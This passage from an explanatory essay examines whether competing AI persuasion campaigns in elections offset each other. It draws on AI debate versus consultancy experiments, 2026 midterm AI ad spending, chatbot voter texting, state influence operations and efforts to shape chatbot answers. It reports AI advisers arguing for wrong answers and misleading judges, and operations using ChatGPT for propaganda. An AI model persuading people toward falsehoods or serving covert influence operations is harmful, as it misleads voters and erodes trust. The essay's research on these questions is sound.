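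Requiring each claim a chatbot makes to be accurate would narrow the gap between an honest and a dishonest campaign but not close it, because accurate claims can still mislead by leaving out context. An opponent can supply that context, which a fact-checker of single claims cannot, but this only helps voters who hear both sides.

### Hearing two opposing AIs

Experiments on AI debate test what happens when people hear both sides. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question in front of one person, called the judge. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, which is right half the time.

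Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The judges assessed claims about the disease, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them. When two copies argued opposite sides, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single copy argued one side, a format called consultancy, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptical and mainstream judges both gained about 7 percentage points from debate.

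The consultancy results explain why a single adviser didn't help. Advisers were more persuasive when they were right: they corrected a wrong judge about 75% of the time, while wrong advisers talked a judge out of the right answer about 51% of the time. But more judges had started out right, so more could be misled. In total, judges gave up about 71 correct answers and corrected about 62 wrong ones.

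A newer study found a larger gain from debate, but its size is harder to interpret. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total on little-known scientific and technological topics. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who talked to a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so a debate that only made people unsure enough to guess would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 of the 16 points. Rahman and colleagues' judges started above 50%, so doubt alone would have lowered their accuracy. Their smaller gain is therefore better evidence that debate favoured the truth.

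In Carro and colleagues' human groups, discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In some groups of AI judges, wrong answers were more persuasive than right ones. When one of three copies of the same model disagreed with the other two, it switched from a right answer 25.8% of the time and from a wrong one 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, so conformity among near-identical judges seems a better explanation than any general appeal of falsehood.

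In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, judges changed about a quarter of their judgments after a debate, and more of those changes were from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Opposing arguments from two equally capable AIs therefore do not always cancel out on factual questions, and in these experiments they moved judges towards the truth.

### How far this applies to politics

Many political disputes have no true answer. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, but how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay is a question of values. AI can change minds on value questions too. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from political values, and the chatbots significantly shifted their attitudes. The conversations suggest that moderates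 were the most easily convinced, while people with more extreme views may have become more entrenched. Neither side of a value dispute can gain an advantage from having the truth on its side, so it is more plausible that competing campaigns would cancel out. The nearly equal effects of the rival candidates' chatbots in Canada and Poland are consistent with this, even though one side's claims were less accurate in each country.

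Elections also seldom resemble the debate experiments, in which judges saw both sides together, on the same question and at equal length. Talking to one campaign's chatbot is closer to consultancy, which left accuracy roughly unchanged on average and led many people to give up correct beliefs. If two campaigns reach different voters, each could lead its own audience to do the same, and no one would hear the reply that makes debate work.

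Speed matters too, because a rumour may start only days before a vote, when there is little evidence to refute it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot debunking 3 to 11 days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, debunking lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on facts and more on urging caution. Neither experiment tested using a chatbot to promote conspiracy theories, which might be easier while no one can yet disprove an invented detail.

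A correction must also reach the people who were misled. In the first study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, bunking left people 13.6 points above their starting belief, and the correction left them 5.8 points below it. If the correction reached only half of those who were misled, their average belief would still end up 3.9 points above where it started. It would have to reach about 70% to bring the average back to its starting point, and the other 30% would remain fully misled. Waiting for the effect to fade may take longer than a campaign has left, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

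## Reach and results in the 2024 and 2026 elections

The argument that rival campaigns cancel each other out assumes that both sides reach the same people. Laboratory experiments can't test this, because the researchers recruit an audience for each side. Real campaigns compete for voters' time and seldom get equal shares of it.

In the 2026 US midterms, Republican Senate candidates benefited from $267 million of advertising in the two weeks to October 11, and Democrats from $196 million, according to *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), a report by the Wesleyan Media Project, whose academics track political ads. Spending for Republicans was 36% higher but bought only 20% more broadcast airings, because more of it came from outside groups, which pay more per ad. Two campaigns with the same budget could therefore still differ in reach.

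The imbalance was larger within some states. In late October, 93% of the ad spending in Georgia's Senate race was pro-Democratic, compared with 33% in Texas, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). If AI made all these ads more persuasive by the same amount, this would mostly help the Democrat in Georgia and the Republican in Texas.

### The scarcity of attention

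Sceptics think it matters more that neither side reaches many people. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, similarly argues that AI can produce far more political content, but people have no more time to read it.

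Most people spend little of that time on politics. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (2020) that news of every kind makes up at most 14.2% of Americans' daily media use. Campaign messages have to compete for a share of that news time or interrupt people's other media use.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants agree to a long conversation and the AI can write full paragraphs to someone who trusts it by default. Tadepalli also suggests that people who sign up probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That last point is weaker, since chatbots have also led people who believed a conspiracy theory to doubt it.

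The sceptics' argument implies that campaigns have weak effects, not that they offset each other. The two explanations lead to different outcomes when one campaign finds a way to hold people's attention. If offsetting keeps opinion stable, the rival copies the method and catches up. But if opinion is stable because attention is scarce, the first campaign may keep its lead, because voters who spend time with its chatbot have less time for the other side's.

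### What researchers counted in 2024

PolitiFact noted that the 2024 US election was the first with wide public access to AI image, audio and video generators. Experts warned that fakes could mislead voters. Several groups then tried to count the AI content and found little.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide. In half of the 78 cases, nobody meant to deceive. For the other half, they estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI.

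The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, counted 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the 2024 British, French and European Parliament elections. It found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results, according to VICE. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checking partners rated around major elections that year.

All these methods miss a great deal. A few months before the US presidential election, researchers at Brookings noted that their own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples. A wider collection at Purdue University, which included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017. The Brookings team thought even this was far from representative. A case enters such a database only if somebody notices it, which favours striking videos over text. A fundraising email drafted with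 ChatGPT leaves no visible trace. Meta's figure likewise depends on what fact-checkers choose to check and whether they recognize AI.

The counts also don't measure influence. In Indonesia, the party Golkar used AI to make a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, then won the presidency, as NPR (2024) reported. The video would add one to the count whether it won many votes or none.

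Few American campaigns seem to have used AI to persuade voters in 2024. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns, and found only a handful of candidates using AI. Three companies said campaigns would buy their products only if the public never found out. The 2024 elections therefore can't show that rival AI campaigns offset each other, because that requires two efforts that are each large enough to move people, and most races hardly had one.

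For the same reason, the 2024 elections are weak evidence of what happens when campaigns use AI heavily. Campaigns had held back partly because they feared how the press and public would react. PolitiFact reported signs that this reluctance was easing, helped by the Trump administration's regular use of AI images. But heavier use doesn't by itself overcome the sceptics' objection, because the extra messages compete for the same hours of people's attention.

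### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The use of AI in political ads grew in 2026. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) identified AI-made or AI-enhanced ads through AI disclaimers, news reports and AI visuals in ads the project already tracked. The project had found 33 by late May, with about $20 million behind them, and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million. Spending reached $137 million by mid-October and at least $187 million by the end of the campaign. That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 cycle's total, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

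The tally is a minimum because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI use, and 69% of the ads identified by September carried no disclaimer. The partisan split may also differ for uses that aren't visible to the public. In a survey that summer, 87% of campaigns and strategists said they used AI in their work, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026).

Democrats deliberately avoided AI ads. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report saying that they portrayed Republican AI ads as the work of a party that doesn't care about the truth. A campaign can also respond to a rival's new tool by attacking its use, whereas the argument that campaigns will cancel each other out usually assumes it will copy the tool. Attacking the tool's use costs less and may work better if voters dislike the tool.

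Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the left and right both distrust AI. She thinks the Texas Republican Ken Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes he used on their own. But the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says in the same article that a fake can keep its emotional impact even when viewers recognize it.

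Some AI videos may also have missed the voters the candidate needed. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that they mostly spread among online influencers who already support the candidate. That could bring in donations and followers from across the country, but a candidate for mayor needs votes in one city.

### What the midterm results can show

Republicans ran most of the AI ads and lost heavily. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas.

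Tadepalli finds stronger evidence in the polls, which underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages were changing minds, Republicans should have done better than their polls, because the polls would have partly missed a late swing towards them.

This inference has several weaknesses. One is that voters persuaded by an AI ad in September would already have told pollsters their new preference in October. Wesleyan had counted $137 million of the $187 million by mid-October, so most of the spending came early enough to affect the final polls.

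Errors in turnout models may also help explain why the polls were wrong. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, compares final national polls that put Democrats about 9 points ahead with an expected winning margin of about 14. He attributes most of the gap to these models, arguing that pollsters surveyed a representative public but misjudged which of those people would vote. If he is right, the gap is weak evidence about whether voters changed their minds late.

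Even if AI ads were very effective, their effect would have been hard to detect. Political advertising for the cycle passed $7 billion, and AI ads made up less than 3% of it. If AI ads were twice as persuasive per dollar as ordinary ads, the roughly $168 million Republicans spent on them would have had the same effect as spending that amount on ordinary ads plus another $168 million, or about 2.4% more advertising overall. If all of a party's advertising shifts vote choice by less than a percentage point, the extra would shift it by a few hundredths of a point, which is too small to detect in polls with a five-point error.

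There was also no control group, so nobody knows how Republicans would have done if they had spent the same money on ordinary ads. A party could find out by randomly choosing which media markets see the AI version of an ad and then surveying voters in all of them.

Campaigns used AI to produce these video ads, but viewers still saw a short message that could not answer them. The large effects in experiments came from conversations full of facts. AI may even make a video worse. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads.

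The midterms are therefore weak evidence that AI-made ads have small effects. They are no evidence that rival AI campaigns cancel out, because one side ran nearly all the AI-made ads. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning to use AI in ads. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) writes that the data AI companies gathered in 2026 will help aim future ads at very narrow audiences. Any benefit would probably come from choosing whom to reach, since tailoring the message adds little.

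### Text conversations with voters

A few campaigns did try something closer to the experiments. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican district in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. The chatbots work from material the campaign has approved. They can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about.

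Few voters respond. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli. Out of 100,000 people, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. Shorter exchanges can also persuade. Conversations in the Harris–Trump experiment averaged about six minutes, David Rand, one of the researchers, told Marketplace. But even if everyone who replied moved 10 points, as in the best experiments on policy issues, average opinion among the people texted would shift by only 0.17 points. If they moved 1.4 points, the effect of each chatbot in the Harris–Trump experiment, the average would shift by about 0.02 points.

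The examples in earlier sections assumed that a campaign reaches 10% of voters, about six times this response rate. At this rate, their net effects would be about one-sixth as large. People who answer a campaign's text are also probably more interested in politics than most, and may already support the candidate. One campaign's figures are a weak basis for a general estimate, and they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

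### State influence operations

Governments have resources that no small campaign can match. They can employ full-time staff, run thousands of fake accounts and train their own models, which no foreign company can switch off. They can also control the chatbots their citizens use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A dissident in such a country may have an equally good model but no comparable way to reach the public.

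These resources have achieved less abroad. In 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts belonging to a Chinese operation that had posted on more than 50 platforms but reached hardly any real audience. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Gregory Eady and colleagues, 2023) found that 1% of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of exposures. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

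OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on influence operations that used ChatGPT. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised to compare how far operations spread:

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
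| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

OpenAI rated none of the five operations in its first report, in May 2024, above category 2. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. That August, OpenAI placed an Iranian operation, which had written about the US election, at the low end of category 2. By October, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year and had seen none of them use its models to build a viral audience.

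These ratings measure spread, and a post can spread widely without persuading anyone. They also cover only the operations that OpenAI caught using its products, so they leave out any government that runs its own model and any operation skilful enough to avoid notice. A successful hidden operation would be harder to offset than an open campaign, because opponents can't answer a message they don't know about.

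AI may help weak actors more than strong ones. A small group without writers gains more from a machine that writes than does a government that already employs hundreds of writers. Persuasion training also helped weaker models catch up with stronger ones. If this holds in practice, AI would make rivals more evenly matched and the first premise of the offsetting argument more plausible. But it mainly closes the gap in writing. The small group still lacks the accounts, advertising money and state broadcaster that give the government its reach.

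### Chatbots that voters consult themselves

Attention is much less of a problem when the voter starts the conversation. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in Britain. They estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. That is nearly eight times the response rate of the texting campaign.

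Offsetting also has little chance to work in this setting. A voter who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal usually gets one answer, with no opposing chatbot to dispute it. If 13% of voters ask and the answers move them one point in the same direction, average opinion shifts by 0.13 points, nearly as much as the texting campaign could achieve with a 10-point effect. Rival campaigns can still reply elsewhere, but they may not know what the voter read. The company that trains the chatbot, or a government that regulates it, can influence all the answers at once.

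There is no sign yet that ordinary use does this kind of harm. In experiments with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot improved political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. The experiments tested whether people believed true and false statements, so they would not detect a chatbot that was accurate but selective.

Campaigns have begun trying to influence what chatbots tell voters about candidates. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that helps people run for office, built a system called CampSight to track these answers. The group's technology chief, Jordan Haines, told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control". Tim Chambers, a political consultant, advises candidates to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and other sources that chatbots draw on.

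Both men offer such services. Haines's main example is about missing information, not slanted answers. When voters asked about a seat on the Denver area's transit board, chatbots seemed to have no record that the office existed. One candidate fixed this by getting profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia, so that the site would list the race.

Campaigns can counter each other's influence on a chatbot's sources before a voter asks it anything. Rivals can post their own profiles, and Wikipedia's editors can remove a campaign's claims. In a prominent race, many people check these sources, and the chatbot has thousands of others to draw on. In a race for a transit board, it may have only one or two, so the campaign that writes the most detailed one could supply most of the answer. Voters also know least about such races, and a one-sided conversation seems to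 change their views most there.
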